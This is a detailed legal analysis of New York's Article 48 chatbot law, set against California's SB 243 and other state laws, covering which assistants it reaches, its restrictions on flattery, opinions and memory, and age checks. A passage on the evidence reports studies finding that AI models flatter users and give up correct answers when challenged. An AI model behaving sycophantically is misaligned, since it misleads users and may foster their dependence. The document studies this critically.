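*Companion Chatbots* (2026), written two weeks earlier by staff of the Assembly Committee on Judiciary, opens by describing the products differently, as AI systems "marketed specifically to provide users with emotional support" and to simulate friendship or romance. That description would probably exclude ChatGPT, but section 22601 has no marketing condition, and the sentence introduces the bill's subject without examining which products the definition covers. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) had used a looser description, generative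 AI tools that "simulate human connection", which could be read to include or exclude ChatGPT.

The technology industry reads SB 243's definition broadly. TechNet, a trade group, complained that it "scopes in general-purpose AI systems", in comments reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It objected that limits on daily use might suit products built for companionship but not a productivity assistant that a seventeen-year-old uses for schoolwork. TechNet opposed the bill and had a motive to stress its breadth, but the committee's staff, who had no such motive, reached much the same reading.

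OpenAI's conduct is weaker evidence. Early in 2026, it joined Common Sense Media in proposing a ballot measure with comprehensive rules for chatbots. The two halted the measure after other child-safety groups criticised it, but SB 1119 builds on its framework. OpenAI is unlikely to have helped propose chatbot rules that it thought would not cover ChatGPT, though none of this is an admission that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot under section 22601.

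The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises organisations to assess whether any of their consumer-facing chatbots may qualify under SB 243. The Future of Privacy Forum expected uncertainty to continue, especially for "more general-purpose conversational technologies".

Others were more definite. Rogers (2026), writing for the bill-tracking company BillTrack50, named ChatGPT as a covered product, and Rowe (2025), in *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, listed OpenAI with Character.AI and Replika among the companies the law binds. But Rogers described the law as applying to "any company offering a conversational AI service", which omits the social-needs test. That description is close to New York's definition and much wider than California's. His conclusion about ChatGPT is probably right, but he left out the argument about capability needed to support it.

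### Is New York's definition broader?

As worded, New York's definition is broader than California's. It leaves out California's tests of human-like responses and social needs, and it has fewer exemptions, with stricter conditions. The only real qualification is that California may cover some companion apps that don't generate their replies, while New York may not.

The Future of Privacy Forum judged California's SB 243 "slightly broader" than New York's 2025 law, because SB 243 can cover a chatbot that does not retain a user's history or ask unsolicited questions. New York's 2026 definition is now clearly broader than California's.

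In practice, the difference is much smaller for the products most people use. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and almost any companion app probably meet both definitions. A company that offers an open-ended assistant with a memory feature would be unwise to assume its product is exempt in California.

New York's definition reaches further than California's mainly for products built for a specific purpose. New York probably covers an algebra tutor that talks only about algebra, since no exemption clearly fits it, but there is a good argument that California does not, because the tutor meets no social need. California also excludes a video-game innkeeper that improvises gossip about the game's world, provided players can't draw it into other subjects. New York probably covers the innkeeper because its conversation is ongoing and adaptive and the state has no exemption for games.

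A coding assistant is harder to classify. California excludes a bot used only for technical assistance, and one customer talking to it about a divorce might be enough to end that exclusion. To be covered, the bot would still have to be capable of meeting social needs. In New York, a bot loses the exemption if it is able to discuss the divorce.

Smart speakers may be losing their exclusion from California's definition. The exclusion suits a device that sets timers and plays songs. If the manufacturer adds a language model that stores the family's names and follows up on how an exam went, the device may begin to sustain a relationship, and its exclusion would be in doubt. Under New York's definition, adding the language model would probably be enough to cover the device.

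The two laws also require different proof. A New York court could decide whether a product is covered largely by looking at how it works, while a Californian plaintiff needs evidence that the product can meet social needs, perhaps from chat logs, user surveys or expert witnesses. Coverage is therefore more expensive to prove in California, and easier to contest.

California lets injured people sue, so a court there may well rule on ChatGPT before one in New York does. If that court found that ChatGPT is not a companion chatbot because it doesn't meet social needs or form a relationship with users, the ruling would be of limited use to OpenAI in New York.

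### Where the other states fit

Gluck and Fryc, whose chart classed New York's 2025 definition as behaviour-based, sorted the chatbot bills of early 2026 into eleven groups. Three of the groups concern mental-health chatbots. Another three concern companion chatbots, and the bills in them look at:

- what the system is capable of, as in SB 243, "regardless of how marketed";
- how it behaves with a user, as in New York's 2025 law;
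- what its developer intended, as in the GUARD Act, a proposal in Congress that looks at design and marketing.

The remaining five groups define chatbots in general. The widest covers any automated system that simulates conversation, which may include old customer-service scripts. The second also requires the system to use AI. The third covers systems that accept open-ended input and produce content that isn't predetermined. The fourth covers systems available to the public, with many exclusions. The last limits coverage by signs of risk and by size, such as by covering only human-like chatbots that minors are likely to use and that have at least a million monthly users.

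The chart does not include Article 48. Despite its name, "covered AI companion" fits none of the three companion groups, because a system can qualify without any particular capability for friendship, any of the 2025 behaviours or any intent to simulate a relationship. It is closest to the general group, whose definitions cover open-ended systems and in most cases also exclude chatbots that keep to narrow topics.

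These groups are useful for predicting who has to comply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a definition based on conversational capability may cover general-purpose assistants, tutoring tools and wellness apps even when companionship is not their main function. In 2026, several states went further and left companionship out of their basic definitions.

Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act* applies to a "conversational AI service", meaning an AI application, web interface or program that is "accessible to the general public" and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, images or sound. ChatGPT is open to the public and works through conversation, so it appears to qualify.

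Colorado uses nearly the same test. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the official summary of the enacted law, the system must be open to the public and simulate human conversation "through adaptive textual, visual, or aural communications". The bill as introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026), did not include the word "adaptive". Legislators brought their definition a little closer to New York's by adding it.

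Colorado's scheme instead uses companionship to limit an exclusion. A Senate committee adopted an amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), to exclude some chatbot features inside other software if the software is not designed to "simulate emotional companionship" or encourage dependence. The exclusion might cover a help button in a spreadsheet program, but it would not cover a stand-alone assistant.

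Nebraska enacted its Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act as part of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which also contains a law on farm data. The chatbot part began as a separate proposal, *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026), which Gluck and Fryc placed in the public-access group. The *Committee Statement* on that proposal describes an added exclusion for customer-service programs, whose wording about information "strictly related" to customer service resembles New York's exemption.

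Iowa's definition provides the best argument of the four for excluding a general-purpose assistant. As introduced, the Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 2417* required that simulating conversation be the system's "primary purpose". OpenAI could say that people come to ChatGPT for an answer or a finished letter, and that conversation is only the means. The argument is weaker in Idaho and Colorado, where "primarily" describes what the system does, not what it is for. It fails in New York because the definition contains neither "primary" nor "primarily". New York also does not require that the public have access to the system.

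Washington's HB 2225, as it stood in February, took the narrower approach. Gluck and Fryc put it in the behaviour-based group with New York's 2025 law, and counted it among the bills that cover a product only if it asks questions about emotion. If the enacted text kept that model, the maker of an assistant could argue in Washington, as it can under Article 47, that its product answers questions and does not ask about users' feelings unprompted.

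New York was not the first state to regulate general-purpose assistants. Nebraska's governor signed LB 525 on 14 April 2026, and Colorado's signed HB 1263 on 29 May, both before New York's Legislature had voted. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists the Idaho and Iowa laws as signed while S9051 was still awaiting Hochul's decision. Maine enacted a law even earlier, in 2025, that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts Maine's law with narrower laws about companions.

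New York will be among the first states to apply a children's chatbot law this broad. Colorado's duties begin on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. Idaho's law takes effect on 1 July 2027, and Nebraska's committee statement gives the same date.

### What the laws demand once they apply

A law with a wide definition can still be lenient, and James Steyer of Common Sense Media dismissed SB 243 as "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. SB 1119 is much more demanding, but it mostly requires operators to manage risks, whereas New York prohibits specific features. According to the text on GovBuddy, from July 2027 a Californian operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take steps to reduce the risks it finds. If it allows children to use the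 chatbot, it must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent a list of behaviours, including expressing romantic interest in a child and giving praise "disproportionate to the context". The largest companies must also have independent audits by 2029. An operator whose assistant overpraises a child's poem despite well-tested safeguards may therefore comply with California's law, because it took reasonable measures. New York's restriction on flattery has no equivalent defence. Colorado is nearer to California, since it requires "technically feasible measures" against sexual content and simulated emotional dependence.

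## What the twelve restrictions mean for a general-purpose assistant

Four of the twelve features restricted by section 1800(8) concern serious harm. In the New York State Senate's final text, they cover a chatbot that:

- endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or the unlawful use or abuse of drugs or alcohol (paragraph i);
- encourages a user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people, or avoid seeking help from professionals or suitable adults (j);
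- pursues user engagement in ways that override its own safety guardrails (k);
- produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material (l).

The makers of the main assistants already try to prevent most of what the restrictions prohibit, and ordinary schoolwork should rarely involve it. An assistant can explain how alcohol damages the liver without promoting drinking. It can probably explain human reproduction too, because the Legislature borrowed a federal definition of sexually explicit conduct that centres on graphic or lascivious material.

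The other eight paragraphs reach much further into ordinary conversation. They cover a chatbot that:

- suggests that it is a human character, is alive or has human emotions (a);
- states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure (b);
- frames replies as its personal opinions or as emotional appeals (c);
- engages in "flattery or sycophancy" (d);
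- brings up the user's emotions without being asked, beyond a direct response to a prompt (e);
- uses certain personal information from earlier conversations (f);
- deceives minors about being a machine without feelings (g);
- has any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general identifies it by regulation (h).

Bot Mutiny points out that the governor's press release on the law does not mention flattery, personal opinions or engagement. A parent who read only the release would not learn about two of the restrictions most likely to change a homework assistant.

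### Two days of homework

Suppose Maya, a fifteen-year-old in Rochester, uses a general-purpose assistant to prepare a class speech on whether sixteen-year-olds should vote. On Monday she asks for comments on her draft, then asks for the assistant's own opinion on the question. She also mentions that she panics when she has to speak in front of people. On Tuesday she comes back to rehearse.

| Day | A reply the assistant might give | Paragraph | Restricted? |
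|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | "I think sixteen-year-olds should have the vote." | (c) | Probably |
| Monday | "This is a brilliant speech," about a weak draft | (d) | Probably |
| Monday | "As your tutor, I'd cut the second paragraph." | (b) | Probably |
| Monday | "I get nervous in front of a crowd too." | (a) | Almost certainly |
| Monday | "Panic like that is common. Could you tell your teacher?" | (e) | Probably not |
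| Tuesday | "Did you sleep, or were you worrying about the speech?" | (e), perhaps (f) | Probably |
| Tuesday | "Since speaking makes you panic, let's start with one minute." | (f) | Almost certainly |
| Tuesday | "Your speech still needs a conclusion." | (f) | Probably not |
| Tuesday | "Don't go yet, I'll be lonely." | (a) and (c) | Almost certainly |

Paragraph (c) applies to "prompted or unprompted" outputs, so it binds the operator even though Maya asked for the assistant's opinion. Popular AI notes the same problem with a chatbot that answers the question "What do you think?" The assistant can still set out the arguments on both sides and tell her which has better evidence, as long as it doesn't present the conclusion as its own view, which is mostly a matter of phrasing.

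The reply suggesting that Maya tell a teacher is safer than it may look. She raised the panic herself, so the assistant is responding directly to her, and sending her to an adult is the opposite of what paragraph (j) restricts. If the assistant brought up her panic again ten messages later, while she was asking about voter turnout, that would be harder to call a direct response.

Role-play is more of a problem. If Maya asks the assistant to play the suffragist Susan B. Anthony in an interview for her speech, the assistant would be speaking as a real human individual, which paragraph (a) appears to restrict. The operator could argue that Maya knows it's an act, but paragraph (a), unlike paragraph (g), doesn't mention deception. The assistant could write the interview as a script instead, since a script doesn't suggest that the assistant is Anthony.

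Stock courtesies such as "I'm happy to help" raise the same question on a smaller scale. The phrase literally describes an emotion, though a court might well treat it as a figure of speech. An operator can avoid the argument by having the assistant leave out such phrases.

### What the memory rule forbids

*Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's personality from its personalization. Most of New York's restrictions on ordinary conversation concern personality, meaning how human the assistant seems. Paragraph (f) concerns personalization, so an assistant with no personality could still violate it.

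The paragraph restricts the use of information about a user's mental or physical health or well-being, or "matters personal to the user". It applies if the chatbot acquired the information from the user either "more than twelve hours previously or in any previous user session".

If Maya mentions her panic at eight on Monday evening and starts a new session at half past eight, the assistant can no longer use what she said. If she stays in the same session, the assistant can use it until eight on Tuesday morning, but not after that, even if the session is still open.

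The Legislature did not define "session", but this matters only for the first twelve hours. A session could be one chat thread, one stretch of continuous use, or the time between logging in and logging out. Suppose Maya closes her laptop at nine and reopens the same chat at ten. The assistant can still take her panic into account if a session is a thread, but not if it is a stretch of continuous use. Davis Polk found a similar gap in the 2025 law, which requires three-hour reminders but does not specify when one interaction ends and another begins.

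"Matters personal to the user" is also undefined, and that uncertainty continues beyond twelve hours. The topic of a school speech is probably not personal, so the assistant can remember on Tuesday that the speech lacks a conclusion. It can probably remember a preference for short answers too. Her parents' divorce is clearly personal. Her age, religion and grades are less clear, and a cautious operator would treat all of them as personal.

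### How assistants would have to change

Paragraph (f) restricts the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini when they save personal information. An operator could switch memory off for children, but that alone would not be enough to comply.

Even with memory off, Maya could reopen Monday's chat on Tuesday, and the model would normally receive the sentence about panic as part of the transcript. A language model has no separate step for deciding whether to use that sentence, and anything in the context can affect the reply. The assistant might suggest a gentler rehearsal without saying why, and it would be very hard to establish afterwards whether Monday's message was the reason.

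To be safe, the operator would have to keep old personal messages out of the model's input. It could start a fresh context after every break, which is simple but would lose the draft of the speech. Or it could use a second program to remove the personal parts, but that program would sometimes miss one. Brinsa likewise advises operators to examine what information reaches each response, including anything the software retrieves from earlier conversations.

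The paragraph makes no exception for a user who wants the assistant to remember. If Maya repeated on Tuesday that she panics, the assistant could use the new message. But if she only wrote "remember what I told you yesterday", the assistant would need the old information to understand her.

### Use and storage

Paragraph (f) limits what a chatbot does with information about a minor's health, but an operator doesn't violate it merely by storing Maya's transcript for years. The statute is narrower than Hochul's description at the signing, where she said, according to LaCasse, that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information" of this kind.

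A California State Assembly bill analysis defines an "ephemeral mode" as a setting that permanently deletes a user's conversation history and personal input from the operator's systems within 48 hours after the interaction, so a child using it would leave no lasting record with the operator. In New York, the operator can keep the record even when the assistant does not draw on it.

Paragraph (f) probably doesn't cover training either. Section 1800(8) concerns what a feature does "during" an interaction between the chatbot and the user, and a company would train a new model on Maya's chats after the interaction is over. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of chatbot developers' privacy policies, identified problems with how long developers keep data and with training on children's conversations. Paragraph (f) will do little to help parents who are mainly worried about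 those practices.

### The peanut allergy

*Back in the Chat*, the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the law, gives a troubling example of the memory rule. As Brinsa recounts it, a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child.

The text supports this reading because an allergy is health information, the child supplied it the day before, and paragraph (f) has no exception for safety.

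The assistant could avoid the problem here by telling every child who asks that the bar contains peanuts and is dangerous to anyone allergic to them, since that warning uses nothing this child said. But a general warning works only when the danger is obvious from the question. If the child asks for ten snack ideas, an assistant that can't take the allergy into account might include peanut butter, and it can hardly attach a warning for every allergy and illness to every recipe.

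The same wording could interfere with suicide prevention. If a boy writes on Monday that he wants to die and asks on Tuesday which medicines are dangerous, a good safety system would connect the two messages. Read literally, the restriction would bar this, because the system would be using mental-health information from more than twelve hours earlier. A court would have strong reason to avoid that result, since the law is meant to prevent suicides, and might hold that the restriction covers only conversation, not safety systems. The attorney general could also address the problem in guidance. Until one of them does, an operator should accept the small legal risk, because the risk to the child is much worse.

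### Encouragement or flattery?

In the Future of Privacy Forum's other example, again as Brinsa reports it, a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement or prohibited flattery.

Paragraphs (a) and (b) may be a bigger problem for the operator than flattery. Pride is a human emotion, so the sentence fits paragraph (a) quite well. It also sounds like a parent or a teacher, which could imply the kind of relationship that paragraph (b) restricts. The assistant could avoid most of this by writing, "Telling someone was a good step," which praises the child without claiming a feeling. That wording may not comfort a frightened twelve-year-old as well.

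Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who criticised the law's vague wording to Levy, questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The question matters especially for a general-purpose assistant, whose usefulness depends on responding to whatever the user brings up. An assistant that remarks on how frustrating fractions can be, before a child has complained about them, is much harder to classify than a companion app that says it is in love with the child. Brinsa gives a similar example and thinks even this could raise a question under the paragraph on unsolicited emotional content.

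Flattery is perhaps the least clear term. Popular AI asks whether "That's a smart question" is now unlawful and finds no direct answer in the text. In ordinary English, flattery means excessive or insincere praise, so an accurate compliment wouldn't count. If Maya's second draft is better than her first, the assistant could tell her so and explain what improved. On that reading, the operator would need to make sure the assistant's praise matches the quality of the work.

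Sycophancy is easier to test. AI researchers use the word for a model's tendency to agree with users or please them rather than tell them the truth. An operator can give its assistant a correct answer to a maths problem, have a tester object to it, and count how often the assistant accepts the objection. But the statute doesn't set a passing score.

### Whether one stray reply is a violation

Under section 1800(8), an unsafe feature is a "design feature" that does one of the listed things "at any point" during an interaction. The text doesn't require a pattern. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable.

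This matters because language models vary their replies. If an assistant flatters a user in one reply out of 10,000, and sends a million replies a day to New Yorkers whom the operator hasn't shown to be adults, it produces 100 restricted replies a day. If each counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day.

The operator's best defence is that the law prohibits providing a "design feature", and a rare sentence that the operator trained the model to avoid is hard to describe as one. For example, if an assistant once told a child that it missed its own mother, most people would call that a malfunction rather than a design feature.

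The attorney general could answer that every reply results from the operator's design, including its decision to give children a technology whose output it can't fully predict. Unlike California's law, the statute doesn't excuse an operator that took reasonable measures. The Business Council (2026) complained that an earlier version imposed "strict liability on non-deceptive conduct". Under strict liability, a company can be liable without having intended the harm or been careless.

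"At any point" may also have the narrower purpose of preventing an operator from arguing that a conversation should be judged as a whole because its first two hours were about homework. That reading would fit the supporters' concern about children who drift from schoolwork into personal subjects, and it wouldn't necessarily make every accident unlawful.

A court would probably treat a stray reply as evidence of an unsafe feature and then look for the feature. A hidden instruction to sound like a close friend or a memory tool that brings up old worries would be easy to identify. For the memory tool, one example might be enough, because someone built the software to retrieve what a user confided the day before. A single burst of excessive praise would be much weaker evidence. But an operator can't be sure that a court would accept this reading.

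### The evidence on flattery and attachment

Supporters of the law answer the complaint that it restricts ordinary behaviour by arguing that this behaviour is how children become dependent on a chatbot, whatever the product is called. Common Sense Media's fact sheet says the bill stops features that simulate companionship through "personification, emotional engagement" and the use of data about the user. In the New York State Senate's announcement, Gonzalez's office said the bill would apply to many of the ways chatbots can create emotional connections with minors.

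Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, similarly told the ABA Journal that companion bots "flatter you, agree with you, express needs and desires", and she called the features that keep people online manipulative. Her argument applies to ChatGPT only if general-purpose assistants do the same things with the same effects.

General-purpose assistants do flatter people. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants it tested. The assistants often gave up correct answers when a user challenged them, and they gave more positive feedback on a piece of writing if the user claimed to like it. Training on human ratings seems to be part of the cause, because people sometimes prefer a well-written reply that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI publicly withdrew an update to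 ChatGPT that had made the assistant too flattering and agreeable.

There is also some evidence that flattery affects what people do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

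The replies that harmed people's judgement also made them want to come back, which is probably the best support for paragraph (d). But wanting to use a chatbot again after an experiment is much weaker than being dependent on it.

The evidence on attachment is more mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. Participants assigned to have personal conversations reported slightly more loneliness but somewhat less dependence than those assigned to open-ended ones. Among heavy users, conversations on impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence.

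That last result suggests that people can become dependent on an assistant without treating it as a friend, which supports a law that reaches beyond companion apps. But it also suggests that removing personal talk from an assistant might not prevent dependence.

All participants in both sets of experiments were adults, and none of these studies tested a rule like New York's. Together, they are fairly good evidence for restricting sycophancy, but much weaker evidence for forbidding an assistant to say "I think" or to use what it was told the day before about a child's allergy.

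### When a business runs another company's model

A tutoring company in Albany might pay for access to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and offer it under its own name in its own chat window. The tutoring company is then the operator under section 1800(6) and has to comply.

The model's maker is probably not an operator here, because it provides the model to the tutoring company and has no dealings with the pupils. That could change if the maker also ran the chat window and the company only added its logo. Both might then be providing the chatbot, and the statute doesn't limit a product to one operator. If a teacher tells her class to use ChatGPT, OpenAI is the operator.

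The tutoring company controls some of what the law restricts. It writes the hidden instructions, decides whether to save information about pupils, and can filter replies before they appear. It can also tell the model not to give opinions or call itself a tutor. But the model's tendency to flatter comes largely from training, which its maker carried out. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that companies using licensed chatbots "may have limited visibility and control" over the chatbots' capabilities and design. The maker might also release a warmer version, and the tutoring company would be responsible for the change.

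A sensible company would test each new version before giving it to pupils. The law allows this because an operator's staff don't count as covered users while acting for the operator. They can try to make the chatbot flatter them or claim that it is lonely without creating a violation.

The company could also ask the model's maker to cover any losses the model causes. Section 1802(3) voids terms that shift liability to someone in exchange for access to an operator's product, so the company can't make pupils or their parents pay. It doesn't seem to prevent a supplier from agreeing to reimburse its customer, although a small tutoring company may lack the bargaining power to get such a promise.

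## Why adults who have not proved their age are affected

Article 48 is meant to protect minors, but its restrictions apply by default to every user in New York. Under section 1801(1), an operator may provide the restricted features only if the user is not a covered minor and the operator has used a permitted method to determine that. The operator must therefore withhold those features from an adult who has never gone through such a check.

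### Two conditions and four users

A covered minor is a user whom the operator actually knows to be under eighteen. A child who has never revealed her age is therefore not a covered minor, but the second condition still protects her.

| User | Not a covered minor? | Has a permitted check shown an adult? | May the operator provide the restricted features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known minor: 15, and has told the assistant so | No | No | No |
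| Unknown minor: 15, and has never mentioned her age | Yes | No | No |
| Unverified adult: 40, and has never taken a check | Yes | No | No |
| Verified adult: 40, and has passed a permitted check | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two middle rows have the same answers because the operator can't tell those users apart. As a result, Brinsa writes, every user gets "the child's version until proven an adult".

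For an unverified adult, most of the assistant would work as before. But if a man in Brooklyn mentions on Monday that he has diabetes and asks for dinner ideas on Wednesday, the assistant would not be allowed to use what he said on Monday. If he asks which of two sofas it prefers, it would be allowed to compare them but not to present a choice as its own opinion.

The "yes" in the last row means only that Article 48 doesn't forbid the features. The operator can still refuse to provide them, and other laws still apply, including those against child sexual abuse material.

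Section 1801(1) does not let parents consent to the features for a child, so the parents of a child with a peanut allergy could not authorise the assistant to remember the allergy. By contrast, New York's law on social media feeds, the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, lets a platform give a minor a personalised feed if a parent consents.

### What "actual knowledge" still does

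In its May memo, the Business Council of New York State argued that the bill set "two conflicting standards", because it defined a covered minor by what the operator knew but elsewhere required the operator to check everyone's age. The council pointed out that neither California's SB 243 nor New York's own Article 47 requires age checks for all users. The Senate's earlier print of the bill already had both standards, and legislators kept them.

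The two conditions are compatible. The word "and" joins them, and an operator can satisfy both, though the second is harder to meet. Fox Rothschild likewise concluded that the law uses the language of actual knowledge but "effectively shifts the burden toward affirmative age assurance". If knowledge were the only test, an operator would have a reason never to ask anyone's age. Popular AI notes that not asking does not establish that a user is an adult.

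The second condition must require a check of age itself, because section 1804(1) in the New York State Senate's final text refers to a user's "minor or adult status". The condition is drafted a little carelessly, though. Read literally, it requires the operator to determine that the user is not a "covered minor", which could mean only that the operator doesn't know of her age. The operator could establish that from its own records, so the condition would have no effect.

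Actual knowledge matters most when an age check gets the answer wrong. If a seventeen-year-old passes a permitted face scan, the operator has used a proper method and doesn't know she is a minor, so it appears to comply when it gives her the restricted features. If she later writes in a chat that she turns eighteen next summer, she may become a covered minor, and the operator would have to withdraw those features. It is unclear whether an operator actually knows something that appears only in a transcript no employee has read. A cautious operator would have software look for such statements and act on them.

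The council overstated the law when it described a universal obligation to verify age. An operator that removes the restricted features for everyone in New York doesn't have to check anyone's age. Operators may still want to check as a precaution, because a stray compliment can't violate Article 48 if the operator has properly established that the user is an adult.

### What counts as a check under section 1804

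Section 1804(1) sets the standard for periods when the attorney general's detailed rules are not in effect. The method must be reasonable, guard against circumvention and keep little of the information it collects. When a user enters her own birth date, the operator may rely on it if it makes her fifteen but not if it makes her thirty. This difference makes sense because a child who wants the restricted features has a reason to claim to be older and hardly any reason to claim to be younger.

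The operator must offer more than one method of proving age, and the user needs to pass only one. At least one method must either avoid government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. LaCasse reported that one method must not rely on a government document, which is slightly stricter than the text. Under the text, an operator could apparently offer two methods that both use a passport, as long as an outside company handled one of them and told the operator only whether the user was an adult.

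Section 1804(2) prohibits using information collected for an age check for any other purpose. The information must be deleted immediately after the attempt, even if the check fails, unless state or federal law requires someone to keep it.

On the better reading of the deletion rule, the operator must delete the woman's photograph or passport scan but may record that she passed, because the check produces that result and the operator did not collect it to carry out the check. A very literal reading might seem to cover the result too, and the operator would then have to check her again at every visit.

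Section 1804 doesn't mention shared accounts. If a mother passes the check and her twelve-year-old son then uses her account, the operator has established her age but not his. Section 1801(1) applies to users, so a verified account may not be enough, at least where the operator has good reason to think a family shares it. This could be a real problem for operators whose assistants run on kitchen speakers.

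### The attorney general's rules arrive 24 days later

Section 1801(1) also refers to methods permitted under Article 45 of the General Business Law, which contains the SAFE for Kids Act. (Article 45-B is a different law, on online platforms that minors are likely to use, according to the legal tracker Ungovr.) Hochul signed the act in 2024, and Attorney General Letitia James released the final rules on 28 July 2026. The rules take effect on 25 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act implementing rules*. On 24 November, Alajaji (2026) still expected them to take effect in January, in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation.

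Article 48 starts on 1 January, so the general standard in section 1804(1) governs age checks for the first 24 days, unless the attorney general brings separate chatbot rules into force sooner. After that, operators have to refer to the much more detailed SAFE rules.

ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes three types of method that those rules allow:

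- estimation, which judges age from a physical or behavioural trait, for example in a selfie or a voice recording;
- inference, which draws a conclusion from other verified information, such as activity on the platform or the history of an email address;
- verification, which confirms age from an identity document or an official record.

Inference is probably the least familiar method. Andy Lulham of Verifymy, a company that sells age checks, explained one version in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026). Verifymy looks at where someone has used their email address before, without reading their email. If they have used it with a mortgage provider or a credit card company, for instance, they are likely to be an adult.

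An accredited third party must test and certify each method every year. The rules allow a method to mistake a minor for an adult at most 1% of the time for children aged 8 to 13, with the limit rising to 15% for seventeen-year-olds. If a compliant method mistook a seventeen-year-old for an adult, Article 48 would give that teenager no protection from the restricted features until the operator learned their age.

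Winecoff (2026) points out in *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice, What Can Policymakers Learn* that the rules set no accuracy standard for adults wrongly classed as minors. Testers must measure these errors and platforms must offer an appeal, but Winecoff expects companies to favour methods that turn away too many adults. For example, a face scan that passes only people who look at least twenty-five can keep out nearly all seventeen-year-olds, but many twenty-year-olds would also fail.

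It isn't clear how much of this system carries over to chatbots. Section 1801(1) adopts the "methods" that Article 45 permits but doesn't mention the related duties. The requirements on accuracy and certification probably carry over, because they determine whether a method is permissible. The right to appeal and the presumption of adulthood are less certain to carry over. The presumption lets a platform treat a user as an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no actual knowledge that the user is a minor. Without it, an adult who has no passport and whose email history doesn't establish their age could be limited to the restricted version.

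On 25 January, users may also lose some choice over how they prove their age. Winecoff writes that the SAFE rules generally don't require a platform to offer several methods, although a platform that uses government identification must also offer an alternative. If those rules replace the list in section 1804(1), an operator that had to offer two methods on 1 January could offer only a face scan from 25 January. The attorney general could prevent this by writing rules for chatbots under section 1803.

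### From a few companion apps to mass-market assistants

Because the definition appears to cover general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps, these checks may affect people who want help with a tax form or a cover letter, not only people looking for an artificial friend or partner. Those who want everyday help are probably a much larger group, as ChatGPT's lead over Character.AI in Pew's survey of teenagers suggests.

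A companion app without simulated feelings, relationships or long-term personal memory has little left to sell, so its operator will probably check nearly every user's age. An assistant is still useful without those features, so its operator can reserve them for verified adults.

Assistants that people can use without an account are a harder case, because the operator has to give a visitor the restricted version unless it checks his age each time, even if he passed a check the day before. Coverage also depends on the user's location, so an operator that can't reliably tell where its users are may decide to apply New York's restrictions to users elsewhere too.

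### How the main companies handle age

The largest providers had age measures in place before New York passed Article 48. OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under eighteen from signals such as the age of the account and the hours it is active, and applies the teenage settings when the estimate is uncertain. Adults given those settings by mistake can confirm their age through an outside company, for example with a selfie. Google began testing a similar approach in the United States in 2025, using signals such as searches and YouTube viewing.

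This kind of prediction resembles what the SAFE rules call inference, so New York may permit it if it passes certification. But moving an unverified user to a company's existing teenage settings might not be enough. OpenAI designed its teenage settings mainly to limit material such as graphic violence and sexual role-play, while New York also restricts flattery, personal opinions and the use of old personal information.

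Meta also uses software to find teenagers who have given an adult birth date. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters but leave its general assistant available. Winecoff reports that an August 2026 settlement with several states requires Meta to build an age assurance framework to determine who receives the court-ordered protections. A framework built for that purpose doesn't automatically satisfy Article 48.

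Anthropic has tried to keep minors off Claude by requiring users to confirm that they are adults when they sign up and by looking for signs in conversations that they are not. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-eighteens in November 2025 and paired that change with age checks. Neither an adults-only policy nor a user's own confirmation of age is a defence under section 1801(1). If Claude gives its opinion to a fifty-year-old in Albany and Anthropic has checked his age only by asking him, Anthropic hasn't met the second condition.

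### The privacy objection

The Business Council warned in its memo that age checks would make operators collect sensitive data about all their users, including adults, and that the privacy and security risks might outweigh the benefit to children. This objection is stronger for assistants than for many other websites because people tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A passport scan could attach a legal name to a previously anonymous account.

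Supporters answered that the checks could protect privacy. Common Sense Media promised "privacy protective age determination methods" in its fact sheet and said the attorney general could develop them further. James Steyer called for "strong, privacy-protective age assurance" in the New York State Senate's announcement of the bill.

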